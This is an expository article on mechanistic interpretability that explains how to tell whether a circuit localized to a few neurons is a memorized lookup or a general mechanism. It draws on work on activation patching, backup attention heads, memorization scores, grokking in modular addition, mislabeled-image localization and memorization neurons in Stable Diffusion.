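# Memorized Lookups and General Mechanisms: How to Tell Which One a Localized Circuit Is

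## What it means to locate a behavior in a network

Localization is the attempt to find which parts of a trained neural network a given behavior depends on. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by how its internal parts work. Researchers sometimes localize a behavior to a few neurons out of hundreds of thousands, and those neurons seem to matter for only a few inputs. Such a finding is harder to interpret than one might expect.

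Suppose a researcher switches off ten neurons in a language model, and the model then fails on only 40 of the thousands of prompts she tries. The neurons could be a memorized lookup that stores the answers to those 40 prompts, learned in training. Or they could be part of a general mechanism, a computation that would also give correct answers to prompts absent from training, and the 40 are the prompts in her collection that depend on it.

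Both readings predict the same 40 failures but differ on the prompts she did not try. That difference matters if all 40 concern a dangerous chemistry procedure and her job is to certify that the model can no longer help with it. If the neurons were a lookup, she has deleted 40 answers. Those may be all the model had, in which case the job is done, but it may still be able to work out a 41st by another route, which would make the certificate false. If the neurons were a general mechanism, deleting them also affected cases that nobody listed, and she needs new prompts to learn which ones. She also has to check whether another part of the network can do the same work.

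### The parts of a network

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A final step turns the logits into probabilities. The model's weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. Llama3-8B, a model from Meta, has about eight billion of them. The activations are the numbers the model computes anew for each input.

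Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers, consist of neurons and work on each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which all later components read. So even a small model is densely connected. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that has become a standard research subject in the field, has 144 attention heads and twelve MLP layers, and *MechRL* (2026) reports roughly 32,000 connections among them.

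A unit is any part of the network that a researcher can single out: a neuron, an attention head, a direction in the weights, or a feature that a separate program has learned to detect in the activations. A circuit is a set of connected units that together produce a given behavior. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, draw the model as a graph, with units as nodes and their interactions as edges, so a circuit is the part of the graph responsible for the behavior.

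MLP neurons need a closer look, because so many claims about stored knowledge concern them. An MLP layer computes, leaving out constant terms,

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the content of the residual stream at one position and i runs over the neurons. Each neuron has two lists of weights. The product of x with the first list, the key kᵢ, is large when x contains the pattern that the key matches. The function f typically turns negative results into zero, so a neuron with no match stays silent. The second list, the value vᵢ, is what the neuron adds to the stream, in proportion to the match.

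Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested this picture on a 16-layer model. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Some were shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", and others concerned meaning, such as text about television shows. The evidence on values was weaker. In the upper layers, the next token a value ranked highest matched the real next token of the key's top example in up to 3.5% of cases, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower ten layers, the two almost never matched. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and the top token of their combined output was usually not the top token of any single neuron. Later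 work still describes feed-forward layers as key-value memories. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares neurons with the features found by sparse autoencoders, the best-known programs for learning features from activations, and concludes that the neurons are nearly as interpretable.

The word "memory" is misleading here, because a neuron with a key-value structure can implement either a lookup or part of a general mechanism. For example, a key that matches any mention of a television show will also match shows that appeared after training.

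We can't tell from the training process alone whether a circuit is a memorized lookup or a general mechanism, because storing an answer and working it out both lower the training loss. During training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the loss is higher the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Each training step moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this step many times.

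### From a prompt to a circuit

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the circuit behind mental arithmetic in Llama3-8B and three other models. Their running example, "226 - 68 =", is enough to illustrate all the basic tools. The input is four tokens, and the correct output is 158.

The crudest tool is ablation, which means switching a unit off to see what changes. One can set the unit's activity to zero, but zero is arbitrary. Wang and colleagues noted that later units may rely on the average activity as a baseline, and they got noisy results with zeros. Mean ablation instead replaces the unit's activity with its average over a reference set of prompts. If those prompts are all arithmetic problems, the average keeps what they share (that this is arithmetic and a number comes next) and removes the numbers and operator, which differ between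 them. If the model then fails to answer 158, the unit carried information about this particular problem.

Activation patching is more precise. The researcher first runs the model on a second prompt, say "21 + 17 =", and saves the activations. Then she runs it on "226 - 68 =" and, at a single unit, replaces the activity with the saved one. If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, the unit carries information that decides between the two answers. Nikankin and colleagues scored each unit by the average of two relative changes:

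E = ½ [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

with P the probability before patching and P\* the probability after. To take invented numbers, if patching lifts 38 from 1% to 5% and cuts 158 from 80% to 40%, then E = ½ (4 + 1) = 2.5. They averaged such scores over many prompts. Few attention heads mattered, and each of those carried information from one position to the last. The middle and late MLP layers mattered a good deal at the last position, where the answer has to appear.

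Which units activation patching finds depends on the second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the units that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds those that deal with the language. Similarly, patching "226 - 68 =" from "226 + 68 =" would find units that handle the operator but not those that handle only the numbers.

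Once there is a candidate circuit, one can test it as a whole by keeping it and mean-ablating everything else. Faithfulness is the share of the model's behavior that survives:

F = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (whole model − everything ablated)

Nikankin and colleagues measured behavior by dividing the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit, and their circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four arithmetic operations. In the circuit's middle and late MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. One of these neurons, in layer 24, activates strongly on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. On "226 - 68 =", it slightly raises the logit of 158, and neurons with different activation patterns contribute the rest of the increase.

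A circuit's faithfulness score can be misleading. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small, which had a published faithfulness of 87%. Other reasonable ways of ablating the rest of the model gave scores above 100% or below zero. Even with a single method, the score varied widely between prompts, so a good average hid many prompts on which the circuit did not match the model.

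If the ten neurons were a lookup that held the answer to every test problem, they would still be perfectly faithful on those problems. Testing on fresh prompts helps only if the prompts are also new to the model, since a problem that played no part in the search for the circuit may still have appeared in the training text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for several kinds of evidence before accepting a circuit: patching restores the behavior, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. Only the last can help distinguish a lookup from a general mechanism.

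### Necessary units and sufficient units

A unit is necessary for a behavior if the behavior fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behavior when the rest of the network lacks the relevant information. Heimersheim and Nanda match these two properties to the two directions of patching. Patching activity from "21 + 17 =" into the run on "226 - 68 =" tests necessity by checking whether the answer 158 disappears. Patching in the other direction tests sufficiency by checking whether 158 appears. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) applies much the same distinction to grammar. In that paper, a component is necessary if mean-ablating it nearly eliminates the model's preference for the correct verb form, and sufficient if swapping its activity between a singular and a plural sentence shifts the prediction accordingly.

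A unit can contribute to an output without being necessary for it. Suppose unit A adds 2.0 to the margin of 158 over its nearest rival, and unit B is a backup that is inactive while A works but adds 1.4 when A is missing. Removing A then lowers the margin by only 0.6.

| Units switched off | Margin for 158 | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | – |
| A | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 2.0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 2.0 |

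A does all the work but appears to do less than a third of it, while B appears to do nothing. The numbers are invented, but the proportion is plausible, since Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups restored about 70% of what the model had lost. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup, such as B, can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant unit by any score computed one unit at a time on the intact model.

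The classic real example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model answers "Mary", and three attention heads, called "name movers", copy the name to the output. When the researchers switched off all three, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Gong and colleagues found that the same removal reduced a margin of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing the name movers together with eight documented backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

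Not every head labeled "backup" acts as one. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that three of the four backup heads most like name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, so they contribute even when there is nothing to back up. Others do act as backups, including one head whose effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed.

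*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy, illustrated by two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have, so removing her throw alone doesn't change the outcome. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock misses, removing her throw leaves the bottle intact. In a network, this means freezing the later units at their original activity while removing the earlier one. In the table, removing A while keeping B silent causes the full drop of 2.0. In GPT-2 small, the ordinary score ranked the backups above the name movers, 0.74 to 0.14. Averaging over different choices of frozen units reversed the order, with 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers.

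Researchers don't yet know how common backups are. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing a circuit in four models and searching for a second one. The search found no compact backup, though it could have missed a diffuse one. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), however, describes 79 heads that by themselves keep about 60% of the model's margin, while no single one of the heads it labels "readers" and "brakes" is necessary in the intact network. The ten neurons might likewise contribute to thousands of prompts, even if removing them matters on only the 40 where nothing else can compensate.

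A component can also be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 still identified indirect objects well after they knocked out any one MLP layer except the first, but this doesn't show that the first layer is where GPT-2 identifies them. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore gives each circuit two scores. The first is how much removing the circuit reduces performance on the target task, and the second is that reduction minus the average reduction on other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, the heads chosen by one standard method had a first score as high as any on four of five tasks, but their second score was negative on three, meaning that removing them hurt the other tasks more, on average, than the target task.

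### Unlearning

Ablation and patching interfere with a model while it runs but leave its weights unchanged. Unlearning changes the weights to try to remove some chosen knowledge or ability permanently. It usually uses a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples on which its performance should stay the same. To remove subtraction, one might put a few thousand subtraction problems in the forget set and addition problems and ordinary prose in the retain set. A simple method adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, while training normally on the retain set to keep the loss there low.

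Localization seems well suited to unlearning. If a model has a circuit for subtraction, one could remove the ability by altering only that circuit's weights. But poor performance on the forget set, the list of problems to be unlearned, doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to subtract. A model that has lost only its stored answers to those problems would also do badly. Evaluators therefore also test problems outside the forget set, and some briefly retrain the model to see how quickly the skill returns.

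## What separates a memorized lookup from a general mechanism

A model can get a training example right because it saw that example, or because the other examples taught it enough to work out the answer. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this difference into a number. The memorization score of an example is

mem = P(correct | trained with the example) − P(correct | trained without it)

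These are probabilities because training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights. Each is the share of models that would get the example right if many were trained on that version of the data. If 95 of 100 models trained with an oddly angled photograph of a bobsled label it correctly, but only 15 of 100 trained without it do, its score is 0.80. For an ordinary photograph the counts might be 99 and 97, which gives 0.02. Accuracy on the training data would hardly distinguish the two photographs. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized when the score exceeds some fixed value, such as 0.5.

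Computing the score by leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) instead estimated it with thousands of image classifiers, each trained on a random 70% of the data. Every model counted as "with" for the images in its sample and "without" for the rest. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. The highest-scoring images were atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled.

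The score describes how a training procedure behaves on an example, not which units produce the answer. Feldman and Zhang did find a rough clue about location using CIFAR-100, a smaller image collection. When they retrained whole networks on the random samples, 18,099 images scored above 0.25, but just 38 did when they kept one trained network's earlier layers fixed and retrained only the last layer. Most of the memorization therefore happens before the last layer, but that part is nearly the whole network.

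A high score also doesn't show that the model has stored only a lookup. In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. The two images usually looked alike. On CIFAR-100, removing the training images in such pairs cut accuracy on the matching test images from 72% to 45%. A lookup gives correct answers only for its stored cases, but these memorized images helped the model classify images outside its training set.

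Feldman attributes this to the long tail of rare types in real data. Suppose a dataset of n images contains a single picture of some unusual kind of bird. Birds like it may make up about 1/n of all images, in which case learning the label will help classify the next one. Or the picture may be a one-off or a labeling error, in which case learning the label won't help with other images. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the most accurate policy is to memorize the label in both. Feldman works this out for 50,000 samples from 50,000 types, where the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are then the only one of their type. With ten possible labels, a learner that doesn't fit these samples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable 15%.

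The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out that it is unclear how well this theory describes typical datasets. A later paper, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), extends the theory, arguing that a model can also handle new combinations by composing rare examples it has memorized.

### Four questions to ask of a unit

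A researcher with ten suspicious neurons needs questions about units rather than examples. Four are useful, and it is easy to run them together:

- How wide is the unit's input range? Ablate it on a large, varied collection of prompts and record where the output changes.
- Does it help on held-out inputs? Ablate it on inputs absent from training and see whether correct answers turn into wrong ones.
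- Does it depend on particular training examples? Train again without those examples and see whether anything still forms that does the same work.
- Does its storage cost grow with the number of cases? Train on more cases of the same kind and see whether the network needs more weights, or larger ones, to handle them.

Memorized lookups and general mechanisms differ by definition in how they handle held-out inputs, so testing a circuit on such inputs shows directly which one it is. The other questions give only indirect evidence, but they matter because held-out inputs are hard to find for a model trained on much of the public internet.

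### Addition modulo 113

A toy problem gives the clearest known contrast. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and find the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such problems, and a table of answers needs an entry for each.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on problems of this sort. A network would get all its training problems right but fail on new ones, then start getting the new ones right much later in training. The researchers called this grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reproduced it in a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830 of them. After about 10,000 passes through the data, accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. They then worked out what the network was computing.

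The method resembles adding hours on a clock face. For a frequency k, the number a corresponds to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network computes an answer in three steps:

1. The embedding, which converts each input token into activations, supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
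3. The output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) for every possible answer c, and add up the results for several frequencies to get the logit of c.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. For 100 + 50, frequency 14 gives the right answer, 37, a value of 1, but it gives 45 a value of 0.998. Frequency 35 gives 45 a value of −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets 1.4.

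Ablation supports this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the other components of the logits were slightly harmful.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the circuit as it formed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized answers without using the five frequencies. The trigonometric circuit formed between then and about pass 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy rose sharply only afterwards, as the network lost its memorized answers. So for thousands of passes, the network contained both a lookup and a developing general mechanism for the same problems. A researcher who judged it at pass 5,000 by its failures on new pairs would have seen only the lookup.

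### Why memorizing costs more as data grow

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offered a reason for the switch. It relies on weight decay, a common addition to training that penalizes large weights:

total loss = prediction loss + α · ½‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A network that already gets every training problem right can still lower its prediction loss by raising the logits of the right answers. This usually takes larger weights, which the penalty discourages. Training therefore favors the more efficient circuit, the one that produces a given logit with a smaller norm.

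A memorizing circuit has to store something extra for each new training example, so its norm rises with the size of the dataset. A generalizing circuit already answers the new example correctly, so its norm doesn't need to grow. Suppose, for illustration, that at a given level of confidence the generalizing circuit needs a norm of 30 and the memorizing circuit needs 1 for every 50 examples. The memorizing circuit then needs the smaller norm until the dataset reaches a critical size of 1,500 examples, where the two are equal, and the larger norm beyond that.

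To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks that only memorized and others that only generalized. They trained the memorizers on random labels, which no rule can predict. They trained the generalizers on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the logits' magnitude came from the trigonometric part. The norm needed to produce a given logit rose with dataset size in the memorizers but stayed flat in the generalizers.

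The theory also predicted a new effect. If a network that has already grokked continues training on a small enough subset of its data, it should lose its general ability because memorizing becomes more efficient again. Accuracy on held-out pairs did fall to almost zero when the subset was smaller than a sharp threshold, which was the same for different strengths of weight decay. Near that threshold, at least 6 of 200 training runs settled on a mixture of memorizing and the general mechanism, and one of them got 83% of the held-out pairs right.

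Weight decay can't be the whole story, as Varma and colleagues acknowledged, because grokking sometimes occurs without it. They guessed that ordinary training has some similar preference built in. Later results have made the gap in the theory larger:

- *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay, while the norm of the weights kept rising.
- *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) describes a network that learned modular addition from 80% of the pairs without weight decay, and gives the penalty only a supporting role.
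- *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) tells of turning weight decay off after a network had grokked a different task. The general algorithm survived, and what stopped was a continuing compression of the weights.
- *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) documents networks that trained for a very long time without weight decay and lost their general ability on the original data, an effect outside the scope of the efficiency theory.

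These findings weaken the claim that weight decay causes the switch, but they don't affect the measurement that memorizing more examples takes more norm. The question about storage requirements depends only on that measurement.

### Hard cases

Addition modulo 113 is an easy case because the answers to all four questions support the same verdict. The table adds five more cases, of which only the randomly labeled image is as clear.

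| Case | Input range | Helps on held-out inputs? | Depends on particular examples? | Cost grows with cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigonometric circuit for addition | all 12,769 pairs | yes | hardly | no |
| Randomly labeled image | one image | no | yes, on one | yes |
| Complete table of a finite function | every input | there are none | yes, one per entry | yes |
| Fact usable in many phrasings | any question about the fact | new phrasings only | yes, on texts that state it | yes, with each fact |
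| Rule for a rare construction | narrow | yes | on the group, hardly on any one | no |
| Exception to a rule ("went") | one verb and its compounds | a little | yes | yes, with each exception |

If someone gives a photograph one of 1,000 labels at random, models trained without it will almost never predict that label, so its memorization score will be close to 1. A correctly labeled photograph of a rare type can score just as high. The only difference is that training on the rare photograph also helps a model label similar ones later. A model can therefore depend on a single example and still generalize somewhat from it.

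A lookup can cover every possible input. If a network trains on all 12,769 pairs and stores every answer, it will never make a mistake, and no unseen pairs are left to test whether it memorized them. One could still check by retraining it on part of the data, or by measuring how the circuit's efficiency changes as the training set grows. But storing the answers can be the sensible solution when the function is small enough. Varma and colleagues note that when there are few possible inputs, even the full set may be too small to make the general circuit more efficient than the lookup. Addition modulo 5, with its 25 problems, might be such a case.

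A fact that a model can use in many phrasings is harder to classify. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of these people and tested them on the other half. In Part 3.2 (2023), accuracy was 9.7% when each biography had appeared in a single wording, although such models could recite the text. With five wordings and shuffled sentences, accuracy was above 96.6%.

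The models could not deduce an invented person's birthplace from the data, so they had to store the town whether or not the wording varied. Varied wording led them to attach facts to the person's name, where the model could retrieve them to answer a new question, instead of spreading them over the surrounding words. Such a model generalizes to new questions about people it has read about, but not to people it hasn't. Whether the mechanism helps on held-out inputs therefore depends on whether the questions or the people are held out.

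A circuit that matters on only a narrow range of inputs can still be a general mechanism, because the construction it handles may be rare. For example, a unit might matter only for sentences built like "the sooner, the better", which might be one sentence in several thousand. Ablating it would change nothing on almost any collection of prompts, yet it would help the model continue "the wetter the hay, the slower the", which the model has probably never seen. The unit would depend little on any single training sentence, and the model would need no extra capacity to handle a thousand new sentences of the same form. The ten neurons that matter on 40 prompts could be a unit of this kind.

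The remaining case is a rule with an exception. English speakers turn "jump" into "jumped" by rule but have to store "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study when one learner can do both. In their model, most training labels follow a rule and the rest are random, and the learner must apply the rule to new inputs while recalling the random labels. A linear classifier can't do both well, because if it follows the rule, it gets about half of the random labels wrong. Some learners with many spare parameters can do both by using one component for the rule and the others for storage.

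In real networks, the two components may or may not occupy different units. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained small networks on modular addition after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, the networks learned the rule almost perfectly but also memorized the wrong answers. Neurons with periodic weights, which the trigonometric method requires, carried the rule, and deleting the other neurons removed the wrong answers while leaving accuracy on new pairs high. Networks trained with enough weight decay gave the true sums even for the pairs with corrupted answers.

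Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, found that memorization and the general rule were less cleanly separated in networks with a different activation function. They corrupted up to 80% of the training answers, and the networks did poorly on new pairs. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, accuracy became nearly perfect. The networks had learned the rule, but the errors they had memorized interfered with it. Selecting whole neurons recovered much less accuracy, because individual neurons carried parts of both. Such a neuron can't be usefully classified as either a lookup or part of a general mechanism, though one can still ask which of the two each frequency in its weights belongs to.

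Even "went" isn't a pure lookup, since someone who has stored it can also produce "underwent". It helps with more new cases than a memorized random label does, but far fewer than the rule for "jumped". Lookups and general mechanisms are better seen as the ends of a range, and a unit's place on it depends on how many correct answers it supports beyond the examples it came from. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, describes a similar continuum for training examples, from outliers that help with nothing else to rare examples that help with other cases.

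### The objection that everything is a lookup

A table can represent any function with finitely many inputs, including the trigonometric circuit and even a language model with a limited input length. In a simulation of their theory, Varma and colleagues coded both the memorizing and the generalizing circuit as lookup tables, and gave the generalizing one correct entries for the test inputs. If both kinds can be written as tables, the distinction might seem to depend on how researchers choose to describe a network.

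One reply is to test the network on held-out inputs. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied was trained on about 3,830 answers and got nearly all of the other 8,940 or so right. Random guessing would have got about 80 right. A table of the finished function lists those correct answers but doesn't explain how the network arrived at them. In the simulation, the researchers had entered those answers by hand.

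This reply doesn't work when every input was in the training data, so description length is also needed. The table for addition modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, at just under 7 bits per answer, while the trigonometric rule takes a few lines and five frequencies. For addition modulo 1,009, the table would have over a million entries, but the formula would be the same except for the modulus and the choice of frequencies.

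Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) build a method on this idea in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and look for the split that uses the fewest and simplest components on each input. They note that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network would be perfectly accurate but needlessly long. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applies a similar standard to proofs. Running a small model on every possible input can prove how well it performs, but understanding its mechanism makes a shorter proof possible.

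The relevant length is that of the shortest description of what the weights do, which can be much smaller than the number of weights. The addition network has over 200,000 weights, more than enough to store the whole table. A short description doesn't rule out a lookup, either. Braun and colleagues would count the stored fact that the sky is blue as one simple mechanism, and its description is very short. A description that gets longer with every additional case it covers is the sign of a lookup.

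Researchers can also miss a short description that exists. Liu and Lu recovered the hidden rule because they already knew that networks solve modular addition with frequencies. Someone without that knowledge might have mistaken the weights for a memorized table of mostly wrong answers. Finding a short description that correctly predicts held-out answers is strong evidence of a general mechanism, but failing to find one is only weak evidence of a lookup.

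## Does needing few units mean the content is memorized?

If switching off ten neurons out of hundreds of thousands breaks a behavior, that is only weak evidence that the behavior is a memorized lookup. The inference is appealing because a stored answer seems to need little space, while a general mechanism seems to need many parts. But it assumes that the units whose removal breaks a behavior are the ones that hold its content, and that general mechanisms rarely depend on so few units. Neither assumption holds up well, although the best-known experiment on the question seems at first to support the inference.

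### Mislabeled images

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, trained image classifiers after changing 10% of the training labels to a wrong class chosen at random. A network that reproduces such labels must have memorized them. Earlier studies had placed this kind of memorization in the last few layers. Maini and colleagues checked that claim in three ways:

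- **Gradient accounting.** They measured how strongly the clean and the mislabeled images pulled on each layer's weights during training. The mislabeled images were a tenth of the data, but their total pull was about as large as that of all the clean images together. No layer stood out.
- **Layer rewinding.** They took a finished network and gave one layer back the weights it had earlier in training. The networks had learned fewer than 20% of the wrong labels by the 30th pass through the data. Yet rewinding the final layers to a point before then had little effect on the wrong labels. The layers that did matter differed between architectures, and much the same layers mattered for clean images.
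- **Layer retraining.** They reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the others, and retrained that layer on clean images only. For most layers, the network went back to giving nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have contained the necessary information. A failure to recover the labels would have proved less, because retraining can settle on a different solution.

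They then searched for individual neurons, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabeled images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each image, an algorithm repeatedly removed the neuron that mattered most for the network's answer on that image and least for its answers on others, until the answer changed. This took an average of 5.1 removals for mislabeled images and 15.7 for clean ones. Over 90% of the mislabeled images needed fewer than ten. The neurons removed for mislabeled images were in many layers, and removing them hurt the network's performance on the rest of the training data less than removing those for clean images.

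The count detects wrong labels fairly well. Given one mislabeled and one clean image, it ranks them correctly 89% of the time.

Maini and colleagues also steered memorization into chosen neurons. Ordinary dropout switches off random neurons at each training step. In their version, example-tied dropout, some neurons are always on, and each training image has a small set of its own that is active only when the network trains on that image. After training, the researchers switched off all the image-specific neurons. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 3.1% on the mislabeled CIFAR-10 images and from 99.9% to 90.8% on clean training images, but rose from 79.3% to 82.7% on new images. Most of the clean images the network then got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labeled to begin with. *FairDropout* (2025) has since applied the method to spurious correlations, where a network relies on a misleading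 cue such as the background of a photograph.

This shows that training can confine memorized content to chosen neurons, but not that ordinary training does. The evidence about ordinary training is the number of units removed, which has another explanation.

### Competition from the true label

When a network memorizes a wrong label, that label has to outscore the correct one, which the network's general features still support. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labeled "truck". The general features raise the logit of "cat" by 6, with 15 neurons adding 0.4 each, and the memorized label raises "truck" by 8, with 20 neurons adding 0.4 each. "Truck" then leads by 2, and removing six of its 20 neurons changes the answer to "cat". For a correctly labeled cat with no memorized label, "cat" leads by 6 and still leads after 14 of its 15 neurons are removed. In this invented case, the memorized answer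 uses more neurons than the general one but takes far fewer removals to break.

If this is right, the count measures how far the network's answer scores above the next most likely one. That margin can be small without any memorization. A network may barely favor "dog" over "cat" for a new photograph because the dog in it looks a lot like a cat. Removing a few neurons could then change the answer, although the network has stored nothing about that photograph.

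Two findings by Maini and colleagues fit this explanation. The first is that clean and mislabeled images produced gradients in largely opposite directions. The cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when they have the same direction and −1 when they are opposite, was below −0.75 in every layer for most of the period when the networks learned the wrong labels. The two groups of images were therefore in conflict over the same layers, though not necessarily over the same neurons.

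The other is the accuracy that remained after example-tied dropout. A network that guessed at random among ten classes would match the wrong labels 10% of the time, but the actual figures were much lower. Suppose instead that the remaining neurons treat a mislabeled image like any new image. On CIFAR-10 they would then misclassify 17.3% of them, and since the wrong label is a random one of nine, the error would match it one time in nine, or 1.9% overall. The same calculation works for the other two collections:

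| Images | Wrong labels reproduced, all neurons on | Wrong labels reproduced, image-specific neurons off | Expected if treated as new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 99.3% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The match is close. In these networks, a general mechanism already favored the true label, but the image-specific neurons overrode it. Networks with ordinary training could differ. One could check by recording which class the network assigns to each image after the removals. If a competing mechanism is responsible, most images should be assigned to their true class. Otherwise, they should scatter over the nine alternatives.

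In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) followed the same competition through the layers of language models. They trained four 12-layer models on 12 text classification tasks, with wrong labels on 15% of the examples. At each layer, they measured where the activity for each mislabeled text fell on a line between the average for its true class and the average for its assigned class. The activity shifted gradually from the true class toward the assigned one, starting in the first layers.

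They also replaced layers with the corresponding layers of a model trained on the correct labels. Replacing a single layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorization. In the two tasks they describe in most detail, undoing all of it required replacing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. The method would probably have detected memorization confined to a few layers, because in a control experiment where training on wrong labels could change only two layers, it located those two almost perfectly.

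Five neurons are enough to flip the prediction for an image, while seven layers are needed to remove the memorized labels of a text task. These results are compatible, though the comparison is loose because the data and models differ. An algorithm that picks the most damaging neurons for one example only has to overcome that example's margin, which it can do while most of the support for the memorized label remains in place.

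### Images that survive pruning

Image generators provide a more direct test, because a researcher can check whether a supposedly deleted image still comes out. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start with random noise and gradually remove it, guided by a text prompt through components called cross-attention layers. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, but for some prompts the model produces a near-perfect copy of the same training image every time.

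Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for the neurons behind these copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 500 prompts for memorized images. Their method, NeMo, works in two stages:

1. It switches off neurons in the cross-attention layers that are unusually active on the prompt. It adds more until the first denoising steps no longer look alike for different starting noise.
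2. It switches them back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keeps off only those needed to prevent the copying.

For images that the model copied exactly, a median of four neurons remained. Five or fewer were enough for two thirds of these images, and one was enough for 28 prompts. Switching the neurons off cut a standard measure of similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, compared with 0.80 when the same number of random neurons were switched off. The quality of other images hardly changed.

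Some details already suggested that these neurons did not store the images. Two of them accounted for 17% of the prompts that produced exact copies. One was associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, which are kinds of content rather than single images. Hintersdorf and colleagues also wrote that the neurons trigger the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out.

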